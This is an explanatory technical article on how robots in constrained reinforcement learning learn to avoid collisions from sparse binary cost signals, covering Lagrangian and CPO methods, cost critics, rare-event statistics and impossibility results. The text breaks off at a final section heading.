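# Learning to avoid violations from sparse binary cost signals in constrained reinforcement learning

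## How a robot learns under a cost recorded only at collisions and falls

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that brought more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which represents harm, and limits how much cost the learner may accumulate. Roboticists often define the cost simply, as 1 on any step where the robot collides or falls and 0 on every other step.

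For example, a small wheeled robot has to drive to a marked circle on a floor with pillars, and the circle moves each time the robot arrives. The robot earns reward for getting closer and a bonus for arriving. Its only safety signal comes from a contact switch on its bumper. It may well also have a laser range finder that detects every pillar, but those readings don't indicate that pillars should be avoided. The robot gets that information only when it hits a pillar and triggers the switch.

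Ray, Achiam and Amodei built simulated versions of this setting, called Safety Gym, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The layout of goals and obstacles changes at the start of every episode (one run, 1,000 steps long in their experiments), and the default cost is 1 for an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a much faster successor, still uses a binary cost for hitting solid obstacles.

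### The decision problem

The usual mathematical description is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman treated at book length in 1999. A state $s$ describes the situation at one step (for the robot: position, speed, sensor readings), and an action $a$ is what the robot does next. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state. The reward is $r(s,a)$ and the cost is $c(s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the robot's rule of behaviour, the probability of each action in each state. Last comes the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks whatever lies further off: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37 of a collision now. Each policy then has an expected total reward and an expected total cost,

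$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. The learner has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy is feasible if $J_c(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the cost limit, or budget. Many experimenters, including Ray and colleagues, add up the costs of an episode without discounting. Researchers have also studied stricter constraints, such as a limit at every step, but bounding the expected total is still the most common choice, according to Tomilin and colleagues.

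As a toy example, suppose the robot can reach the circle through a narrow gap, which earns 10 and ends in a collision one time in ten, or by a detour, which earns 8 and never ends in a collision. Its budget is 0.05 collisions per run. Always using the gap causes 0.1 collisions per run, twice the budget, while always taking the detour causes none but earns only 8. The best policy within the budget chooses between the two routes at random with equal probability, which earns 9 on average and causes exactly 0.05 collisions per run. An ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that involves no chance, but Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a CMDP in general does not.

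If all the probabilities in a finite CMDP are known, linear programming can find the best policy (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017, *Constrained Policy Optimization*). The robot does not know these probabilities, so it has to estimate $J_c$ from its own runs.

If the designer replaces the limit with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward at each collision, the robot's best route depends on the size of that penalty. In the toy example, the gap is always the better route if the penalty is below 20, and the detour is always better if it is above 20. Nobody can calculate that threshold without already knowing the odds of a collision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly warns that a robot that loses 100 points per collision may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Choosing penalties gets harder as the number of requirements grows. Roy and colleagues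 trained a simulated character on a navigation task with three requirements on its behaviour, using 343 combinations of penalty weights. None of the resulting policies met the requirements and also did the task well.

### Two ways to respect the limit

Lagrangian methods also use a penalty, but they adjust it during training. The penalty is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and it weighs the excess of cost over the limit:

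$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The learner improves its policy by any ordinary method, with $r-\lambda c$ in place of the reward. Then it measures the cost of the new policy and updates the multiplier,

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Cost above the limit raises $\lambda$, and cost below the limit lowers it. In the toy example, start with $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha=10$. The robot uses the gap every time and exceeds the limit by 0.05, so each update adds 0.5 to the multiplier. It takes 40 updates to reach 20, the value at which the detour becomes as attractive as the gap, and the robot drives through the gap during all 40. Hence the caveat that Achiam and colleagues attach to the method: only the policy at the end of training comes with any assurance of staying within the limit.

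Trust-region methods proceed by small steps whose cost they predict in advance. The best known is constrained policy optimization (CPO), from the same paper by Achiam and colleagues. Each update solves

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\ \bar A_r(\pi)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \bar A_c(\pi)\le(1-\gamma)\,\big(d-J_c(\pi_k)\big),\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The advantage of an action is how much more total reward, or total cost, it brings than the old policy's average choice in the same state. Here $\bar A_r(\pi)$ and $\bar A_c(\pi)$ are the new policy's advantages in reward and in cost, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The right-hand side of the cost condition is how far the old policy's cost is below the limit, scaled to a single step. The term $\bar D_{KL}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\delta$ caps this difference.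 The cap is needed because all the data come from the old policy, so predictions from them hold only for a new policy that visits roughly the same states. If no policy under the cap meets the cost condition, CPO takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that one such update can push the expected cost above the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the settings that Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) used for CPO in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, the bound is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. A binary cost with that discount can total at most $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, so the theorem rules out nothing once $\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly 0.07. It also assumes exact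 estimates.

### The cost critic

Both families need a forecast of how much cost an action will lead to. The robot gets it from a cost critic, a learned function (in practice a neural network) that predicts future cost from a state and an action. The quantity it approximates, here in the notation of *SGPC* (2026), one of the newest methods of this kind, is

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

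Training makes the critic's successive predictions agree. After a step from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, the critic's target for $(s,a)$ is $c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$. A collision therefore raises the prediction for the step on which it happens, and later passes raise the predictions for earlier steps, moving backwards along the run. Until the first violation, every recorded cost the critic trains on is zero.

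Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use a version in which a fall ends the episode. With $I(s)$ equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, their critic satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

so its value lies between 0 and 1 and works as a discounted chance of failing. With a discount of 0.9, an action that leads for certain to a fall ten steps later scores about 0.35.

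The critic's prediction depends on the policy the robot follows afterwards as well as on where the robot is. A critic trained on the robot's early, random behaviour rates even careful actions as dangerous, because reckless ones usually followed. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it has already screened the robot's actions.

Besides its role in the update formulas, the critic can screen actions before the robot takes them. Srinivasan and colleagues set an action's probability to zero if its score exceeds a threshold. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues have the robot draw a new action from its policy whenever the score is too high, up to 100 times. If no action passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest score. They also train the critic to overestimate scores, so that its errors make the robot more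 cautious.

### Why engineers choose a binary cost

The main attraction of this cost is that an engineer can recognise a failure without being able to describe what leads up to it. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it is easy to identify when a robot has fallen over or dropped something, but hard to specify the conditions behind the failure formally, and a poor specification can bias or slow learning. A bumper switch can record a collision without a map of the obstacles, a model of the robot's outline or a chosen safe distance. Where a switch can't detect the failure, a person can label it instead. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses human labels in this way.

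The same cost definition can also be used for different robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. Their cost for body contact is 1 when anything except a foot touches the ground or the robot hits itself, whatever the robot's size and weight. Ray and colleagues argue similarly that a cost can apply across tasks, since a cost for striking a person stays relevant whatever the robot is assembling.

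The designer must also choose the limit $d$. A sensible value is hard to guess for an arbitrary cost function, and Roy and colleagues cite researchers who first trained a learner with no constraint to see what size of number to expect. With a binary cost, the average over steps is the fraction of steps on which the event occurs, so the designer can specify a tolerable rate directly. Kim and colleagues convert a per-step probability $D$ into the limit on the discounted total by $d=D/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a tolerance of one step in a hundred gives $d=1$. If the episode ends at the first failure and there is no discount, the expected total is the probability of failing in an episode, as in the work of Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

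Even a binary cost requires some human judgement. Kim and colleagues also assign a cost of 1 when the robot's body tilts too far or sinks too low, and someone has to set those limits. This takes little work compared with designing a substitute cost, such as one that rises as the robot nears an obstacle. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) describes cost design as needing extensive human effort, just as reward design does.

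### Violations and budget overruns

A violation is one recorded event of cost 1. A policy has a budget overrun if its expected total cost exceeds the limit. The literature often uses "constraint violation" for both, which causes confusion. Achiam and colleagues mean an overrun when they bound the "constraint violation" of a CPO update, while He and colleagues use "zero violation" to mean no collisions.

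A policy can satisfy the constraint and still cause collisions, or violate it and still complete most runs without one. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, so a policy that spends 20 steps of every episode in contact with obstacles is feasible. In the toy example, the best feasible policy collides in one run out of twenty. If the limit were 0.005 and a policy collided in one run out of a hundred, its expected cost would be twice the limit, but 99 runs out of 100 would have no collision.

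The sum also doesn't distinguish one long violation from many short ones. A robot that leans on one pillar for twenty steps adds as much cost as a robot that taps twenty pillars. Eckel and colleagues object to the expected total for this reason and propose also tracking the longest unbroken stretch of costly steps. In their illustration, two paths have similar total cost, but the longest stretch is eight steps in one and three in the other.

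A finished policy's cost also doesn't show how much cost the robot incurred during training. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps taken. In their setting, a rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025, means the robot stayed within the limit on average throughout training. They trained their simpler robots for ten million steps, so a run at exactly that rate would include 250,000 steps with a cost.

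A limit on the expected total cost rules out violations only when the limit is zero. A binary cost is never negative, so an expected total of zero means that the policy has no chance of a violation, as He and colleagues observe. Kim and colleagues consider a zero limit hard to satisfy when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, so they set a small positive one.

How many collisions or falls must a robot experience before it learns to avoid them from a cost recorded only when they happen? Can prior knowledge or a more informative signal reduce that number without introducing new errors?

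## Calculations of what a learner can infer from rare violations

Suppose the toy robot has learned to prefer the detour and now drives through the narrow gap in one episode out of ten. The gap still causes a collision one time in ten, so 1 episode in 100 ends in a collision. The designer has tightened the limit from 0.05 to 0.005 collisions per episode, so the robot collides at twice the allowed rate. Each policy update uses a batch of 30 new episodes, and the robot can estimate its collision rate only from those 30 outcomes.

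### What thirty episodes reveal

The chance that 30 episodes in a row end without a collision is $0.99^{30}\approx 0.74$. The chance of exactly one collision is about 22%, and of two or more about 4%. The robot estimates its collision rate as collisions divided by episodes, so the estimate is zero in about 74% of batches. In the rest it is at least 1/30, more than three times the true rate of 1%.

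For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error

$$e=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}},$$

which is about 180% for the robot's batch. Since $np$ is the expected number of collisions, the same formula gives the number of collisions that a chosen precision costs:

$$np=\frac{1-p}{e^2}.$$

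An error of 10% takes 99 collisions, spread over 9,900 episodes or 330 batches.

| Relative error | Collisions needed | Episodes, if 1 in 100 collide | Episodes, if 1 in 1,000 collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| 50% | about 4 | about 400 | about 4,000 |
| 20% | about 25 | about 2,500 | about 25,000 |
| 10% | about 100 | 9,900 | 99,900 |

Estimating a robot's collision rate to within 10% takes about 100 collisions, almost regardless of how rare collisions are. A robot that collides a tenth as often therefore needs ten times as much driving to reach the same precision.

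These figures also assume a fixed policy, but a learner changes its policy after every batch, so pooling 330 batches would mean averaging over 330 different policies. The alternative is a larger batch, which Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments with CPO. In one task, a simulated point collects apples and avoids bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode. Episodes last 15 steps and a batch has 50,000 steps, so each update uses about 3,300 episodes. A policy at the limit hits more than 300 bombs per batch, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 6%. If the limit were 1 bomb per 1,000 episodes, a policy at the limit would hit about three bombs per batch, and the error would be 55%. CPO's success on this task is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform under strict limits.

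### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot drives $n$ episodes without a collision. If its true rate were $p$, the chance of such a run would be $(1-p)^n$. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline rate solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. One clean batch of 30 episodes rules out only rates above about 1 in 10, which is twenty times the robot's limit. Showing that the robot is within its limit of 0.005 takes 600 clean episodes, or 20 clean batches in a row. Certifying a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean episodes.

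A good robot can also fail the test. One that collides once in 10,000 episodes, ten times better than the requirement of 1 in 1,000, has a 26% chance of at least one collision in 3,000 episodes. A test that allows one collision needs about 4,700 episodes instead.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) met this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. Training took just under 300,000 episodes, and the controller then fell about once in 110,000. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than training took. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the controller, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no way to rank those 36.

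Longer measurements, with 160,000 episodes per version, showed that later versions were not reliably safer. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the same shortage of data, since training encounters too few falls to reduce them much. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with the calculations. Near misses happen more often and would provide the missing data faster, provided that their rate tracks the rate of crashes.

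### The multiplier and the gradient on clean batches

An unreliable estimate matters because the learner uses it to update both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost counts. Updating the policy requires knowing which actions cause the cost.

Let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ that the robot takes the gap, currently 0.1. A policy-gradient method, which shifts the policy towards actions with better estimated results, changes $\theta$ in proportion to

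$$\hat g=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\frac{\partial\log\pi(a_i)}{\partial\theta}\,\Big(\hat A_r(a_i)-\lambda\,\hat A_c(a_i)\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the route in episode $i$, and $\hat A_r$ and $\hat A_c$ are the estimated advantages in reward and cost. The derivative is 0.9 for the gap and −0.1 for the detour. Take a typical batch with three gap runs and 27 detours. The gap earns 10 and the detour 8, against an average of 8.2, so the reward part comes to 0.18 in favour of the gap. The true cost advantages are 0.09 for the gap and −0.01 for the detour, and they would contribute $0.009\lambda$ against the gap. The two parts balance at $\lambda=20$, the threshold penalty in the toy example.

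The robot has to estimate the cost advantages, and the simplest estimate is the episode's recorded cost minus a constant, such as the average cost. On a clean batch every recorded cost is zero, so gap runs and detours get the same estimated cost advantage, which makes the cost part add up to exactly zero. With one collision in the batch, the cost part is $0.03\lambda$, more than three times its true size. The table uses the step size from the earlier example, $\alpha=10$.

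| Batch | Chance | Change in $\lambda$, limit 0.005 | Change in $\lambda$, limit 0 | Push towards the gap at $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 74% | −0.05 | 0 | +0.18 |
| One collision | 22% | +0.28 | +0.33 | −0.42 |
| Two collisions | 3% | +0.62 | +0.67 | −1.02 |

With the positive limit, three updates out of four lower the multiplier even though the robot collides at twice the budgeted rate. The occasional increases are large enough that the multiplier still rises by 0.05 per update on average. At that pace it needs 400 updates to climb from 0 to 20, or 12,000 episodes and about 120 collisions. In practice the robot would do worse at first, because while $\lambda$ is below 20 the reward outweighs the penalty on average and the robot drifts towards the gap.

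A larger step size raises the Lagrange multiplier faster but also makes it jump more after each collision. Achiam and colleagues ran into this problem with the Lagrangian method they used for comparison. When the step was too small, the constraint went unenforced for a long time, and when it was too large, the learner overcorrected and became too cautious.

The multiplier can also fail after training seems to have worked. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a Lagrangian learner on a simulated pendulum, with a budget of 0.01 and a step size of 0.01. For a signal of 0 or 1, an alarm raises the multiplier by 0.0099 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.0001, so 99 quiet steps cancel one alarm. The best policy saved during training had a violation rate of about 8%, while the final policy had a rate of 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points between runs. A spread that wide means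 that most runs ended with violation rates near 0% or near 100%. The paper attributes the decline to a multiplier that failed to hold across runs, but doesn't trace whether quiet stretches caused the failure.

With a limit of zero, the multiplier can never fall, since no batch can have a cost below zero. Raising it has no effect on a batch without collisions, because it multiplies a cost signal of zero. The push towards the gap is then 0.18 whether $\lambda$ is 20 or 2,000. When a collision does occur at $\lambda=2{,}000$, the push away from the gap is about 60, more than three hundred times the usual push towards it, and is based on a single episode.

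*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) treats the reverse problem, where the learner minimises cost subject to a minimum reward, and warns that such swings destabilise methods that train a policy and a critic together. It reweights both terms so that their sum stays bounded. Here the weights would be $1/(1+\lambda)$ on reward and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on cost. The jolt shrinks to 0.03, but on clean batches the push from reward also shrinks by a factor of 2,001, and the robot almost stops learning its task. The drift towards the gap continues, but slowly.

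### Avoiding, forgetting and colliding again

A cost critic can provide a cost gradient even when a batch contains no collisions. If the critic already predicts a cost of 0.1 for entering the gap, the robot can use that prediction in place of the recorded outcome, and the cost part of the gradient is then exactly $0.009\lambda$. The difficulty is getting the critic to learn that prediction and retain it.

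The critic learns the gap's risk from collisions, which stop once the robot learns to avoid the gap. A tabular critic would keep its entry for the gap indefinitely. A neural network has no separate entries, so training it on detours can also change its prediction for the gap. If that prediction falls towards zero, the reward again favours the gap, and the robot returns to it and passes through safely some number of times before it collides and the cycle repeats.

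Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a small game to show this. A player on a hill gets more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it climbs too far. The right policy is to climb when below a certain height and step back when above it. A deep Q-network, a standard method that learns the value of each action with a neural network, quickly found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always climbing, and the player fell again. The game has no separate cost signal, and a fall only ends the episode, but the same mechanism applies to a cost critic. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the same argument about binary costs. A learner that reached zero violations would no longer receive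 any penalty and would lose what it had learned about danger. In their simulations, the usual constrained methods, trained with a limit of zero, kept violating it.

An ordinary replay buffer, which stores past steps for the learner to train on, is of limited help with this problem. If the buffer holds the last million steps and episodes last 1,000 steps, then at 1 collision in 100 episodes it contains about ten collisions, and a random draw of 256 steps includes one of them about once in 390 draws. If the robot improves to 1 collision in 10,000 episodes, the buffer contains no collisions about 90% of the time. A run of 1,000 episodes without a collision, or 33 updates, is enough to overwrite every collision in the buffer.

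Keeping old violations in a separate store that newer data never overwrite avoids this loss. Lipton and colleagues kept such a store for the steps that led up to each catastrophe. They trained a second network to predict danger, drawing half of its examples from that store and half from safe steps, and subtracted its prediction from the learner's value targets. In the hill game, the learner stopped falling within 14 runs. Drawing the catastrophic states more often in ordinary training did not help, so the gain seems to come from marking the steps before a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself. Someone has to choose how many of those steps to mark. In a pole-balancing task, some runs went badly because the warning came only five steps ahead, too late for the learner to recover.

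Old violations can show which situations are dangerous, but they don't give the current policy's collision rate. The Lagrangian algorithm in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore trains the policy on samples from the entire buffer but updates the multiplier from only the most recent steps. Storing collisions permanently would correct the direction of the robot's policy updates when a new batch contains no collisions, but the multiplier would still depend on the same small number of recent collisions.

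To test their humanoid controller, Uesato and colleagues trained a network on records of earlier versions, which fell far more often, to predict falls. They then started test episodes from the poses that the network rated most dangerous. The median number of episodes needed to find a fall was 33, compared with 110,000 when starting from random poses. The method depends on the final controller failing in ways related to the failures of the earlier versions. The tester must also be able to choose the starting pose, which is easy in a simulator.

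### CPO's bound when the estimates are wrong

CPO recomputes the cost's weight at each update, so it has no multiplier that drifts from one update to the next. Its bound on how far a single update can overshoot the limit is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$ with a trust region of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, where $\varepsilon$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. Achiam and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

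In the robot's case the total cost of an episode is at most 1, because a collision ends it, so the theorem is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. Suppose an update raises the chance of a collision in one state from 10% to 11%. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.01, and the bound allows 14 collisions above the limit in an episode that can contain only one. Shrinking the trust region reduces the slack only in proportion to the square root of the region's size. Reducing the slack to 0.01 for the same $\varepsilon$ would require a trust region about two million times smaller. The bound describes the worst case, and CPO's typical overshoot is far smaller, but the theorem can't guarantee that the policy meets a limit of 0.005.

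The theorem also assumes exact estimates, whereas the robot's come from 30 episodes. If a batch has no collisions and the critic has never seen one, the estimated cost and every cost advantage are zero. CPO's cost condition then reduces to $0\le d$, scaled to a single step, which any new policy satisfies, even with a limit of zero. CPO checks each update again before accepting it, but with the same estimates, so the check can't detect a rise in cost. In 74% of batches the robot would therefore take an ordinary reward-seeking step. On a batch with one collision, the estimated cost is 0.033, nearly seven times the limit, and CPO would try to correct an overrun nearly six times as large as the real one. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues allowed for such errors by constraining a larger cost that included a learned prediction of entering an unsafe state soon, but that prediction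 also has to come from earlier violations.

### A cost model that has never seen the event

A large multiplier cannot make up for a missing cost signal, and Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, give the barest possible example. Their method trains policies on episodes that a learned simulator generates, and it updates the multiplier from the cost of real episodes. In the example there are two actions and a single step, with a limit of zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The simulator has learned the rewards correctly, but its training data contained no unsafe event, so it predicts zero cost for both actions. The learner's objective for an action $a$ is then

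$$r(a)-\lambda\,\hat c(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{for the safe action}\\ 1-\lambda\cdot 0=1 & \text{for the unsafe action}\end{cases}$$

for every finite $\lambda$. It picks the unsafe action each time. Each time the real cost is 1, so the multiplier grows by $\alpha$, without end and without any effect. If the learner updated the multiplier from the simulated cost instead, as some earlier methods do, the multiplier would not even rise.

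The example also shows the limits of a guarantee that Shmueli and Shperberg prove for their multiplier. Over $K$ updates, the average measured cost exceeds the limit by at most $(\lambda_K-\lambda_0)/(\alpha K)$, where $\alpha$ is the total step per update. If the multiplier grows more slowly than $K$, the average excess therefore shrinks to zero or below. In the example, the multiplier grows linearly with $K$, so the bound equals 1 and allows a violation at every step. Even where the guarantee applies, it does not limit the number of episodes with a violation.

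The example assumes that the simulator's mistake is never corrected. In practice, the learner would keep taking the unsafe action and recording its cost, and a simulator trained on those records should soon stop predicting zero. It could keep predicting zero if the event is too rare to have much influence on training. If the robot collides once in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost model that always predicts zero is wrong on one step in 100,000, and ordinary training would do little to correct it. Shmueli and Shperberg's own tests were easier. In one of their StarCraft battles, where the learners typically lost about two of eight units, the average error of the cost predictions on stored data was below 1% of the real cost.

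## Proofs that some violations are unavoidable without prior knowledge

Larger batches, a permanent store of old collisions and a steadier multiplier all help a learner make better use of the violations it has already had, but they can't help before the first one. No change of algorithm removes this problem. In Shmueli and Shperberg's example, even a better simulator trained on the same steps would have had no basis for predicting harm.

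### Two worlds that look the same

A robot drives along a corridor that ends in two doorways with identical curtains. One doorway leads to the room it has to reach and the other to a flight of stairs. The stairs are on the left in world A and on the right in world B. The robot has driven along the corridor many times but has never gone through either doorway.

1. So far the robot's sensors have returned the same readings in both worlds, and its cost has been zero throughout. Any record it could have collected is equally likely in either world.
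2. A learning rule turns the record into probabilities of actions. The same record gives the same probability $q$ of going left in both worlds.
3. The robot falls with probability $q$ in world A and $1-q$ in world B.
4. These two numbers add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half.

Any rule that must pick a doorway therefore leads to a fall with probability at least one half in at least one of the two worlds. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly one half in both. The result also applies to Lagrange multipliers, trust regions and cost critics, because they are all ways of turning a record into $q$.

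If the stairs cause a fall only with probability $\mu$, the bound becomes $\mu/2$. If a fall is certain but only one of ten doorways is safe, the bound rises to 9/10. Now suppose a building has 100 of the original corridors, each equally likely to have the stairs on either side, independently of the others. Nothing the robot learns in one corridor helps in the next, so it falls 50 times on average, and in at least one layout it falls 50 times or more. It never needs to fall more than once per corridor, since it can avoid those stairs afterwards. The unavoidable harm therefore grows with the number of unrelated dangers but need not grow with the length of training.

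The argument assumes that the robot must go through a doorway, that what it has tried gives it no information about what it hasn't, and that nobody can tell it what is safe.

Relaxing the second premise requires an assumption about which situations are alike. If the robot could see the top step under the curtain and had fallen down other stairs before, it could use that experience to avoid these. But in this example the doorways look the same and differ only in what lies behind them, so the robot can't use similarity to tell which one is dangerous.

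Relaxing the third assumption requires a person. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner query a mentor, who shows it the action they would take. The robot then learns which doorway is safe without trying the other. The learner also needs some way to decide when to ask, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out.

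If the robot is allowed to stay in the corridor, it can avoid falling in either world, but then it never reaches the room. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) formalizes this trade-off. The learner starts with a set of actions that it knows to be safe, each of which is worse than the best safe action by at least $c^*$. Nothing it observes while using them can show that any other action is safe. A learner that must respect the constraint in every round can therefore never leave the set, and after $T$ rounds its regret against the best safe action is at least $Tc^*$.

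For example, suppose the toy robot knows that the detour never ends in a collision but knows nothing about the gap. If the gap is in fact safe, the robot gives up 2 points of reward per run, or 2,000 points in 1,000 runs, and driving the detour more often never changes this. Guarantees of learning without any violation usually assume a known safe policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, as in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021).

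### Heaven or Hell

In the doorway example, the robot can climb back up and try again. Plaut and colleagues describe a harsher problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. No learner can guarantee a high reward here, and discovering a wrong choice doesn't help because the learner can't undo it.

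Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rule out this case by assuming, for instance, that the environment resets after each episode, as simulators do, or that the learner can get from any state to any other. Some definitions of success also hide the problem by comparing the learner with the best policy from its current state. A learner in Hell then scores perfectly, because every action there is equally bad.

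In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study how much a safe "do nothing" option helps. In each round, their learner sees an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes the situation. It can abstain and earn 0, or commit by running a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and a learner that abstains doesn't find out what committing would have earned. The length $\|x\|$ measures how unfamiliar the input is. Regret is the total reward from making the best choice in every round, minus the learner's total reward. A learner succeeds if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

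Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility theorems, one of which concerns learners that commit in the first round whatever the input. These include standard bandit algorithms, which begin by trying every action once. Suppose that committing earns $1-L\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ is the input's distance from the origin, and that the average distance is infinite, as it is, for example, when the chance of a distance above $R$ is $1/R$ for every $R$ above 1. Then the expected regret from the first round alone is infinite.

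The other theorem applies the two-world argument to learners that may abstain. Every input lies at distance $T$, far from anything familiar. In the bad world committing earns $1-LT$, and in the good world it earns 1. As long as the learner abstains, its record is the same in both worlds, so whether it ever commits can't depend on which world it is in. If it does commit, the bad world costs it $LT-1$ in a single round. If it never commits, the good world costs it 1 in every round, or $T$ in total. Averaged over the two worlds,

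$$\text{expected regret}\ \ge\ \min\Big(\frac{LT-1}{2},\ \frac{T}{2}\Big).$$

With $L=1$ and $T=1{,}000$, that is 499.5. Always abstaining gives an average regret of 500, so no learner can do noticeably better.

Both theorems treat a catastrophe as a loss comparable to everything the learner could earn in the whole run. A binary cost has no such scale, so a designer has to decide how much reward one collision is worth before applying the theorems. Liaw and Plaut note that a loss in their model is irreparable only for a fixed $T$, since a long enough run makes up for any finite loss. The model therefore doesn't cover a robot that breaks permanently.

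The algorithm avoids both failures by committing only on fairly familiar inputs. It draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and cuts it into cubes with sides of $T^{-1/(n+2)}$. It always abstains outside the ball. In each cube, it commits until the average reward there, plus margins for noise and for variation within the cube, falls below zero, and abstains from then on. Inputs inside the ball add a term of order $(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1}$ to the bound on expected regret, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards. Inputs outside the ball add at most $T$ times the chance that an input falls there. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the sum grows more slowly than $T$, so the expected regret per round goes to zero.

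The regret per round can shrink very slowly. Ignoring logarithms, halving it takes $2^{n+2}$ times as many rounds when $n$ numbers describe the situation, which is 16 times as many for $n=2$ and about 4 billion times as many for $n=30$. With $n=2$ and $T=10{,}000$ rounds, the ball has a radius of 9.2 and the cubes have sides of 0.1, so there are about 26,600 cubes, more than the number of rounds.

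The algorithm also needs a good deal of prior knowledge. The inputs must be independent draws from one distribution, the existing policy must be beneficial at the origin, and the learner must know $L$, $\sigma^2$ and $T$. Because the existing policy is beneficial at the origin and $L$ limits how fast rewards change, one commitment can lose at most $L$ times the input's distance from the origin. The learner still incurs losses, because it commits in harmful cubes until it has enough evidence. The smoothness assumption also fits collisions badly, because one centimetre can separate a clean pass from an impact. A designer who assigns a large penalty to collisions would therefore need a very large $L$.

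### One collision per dangerous option

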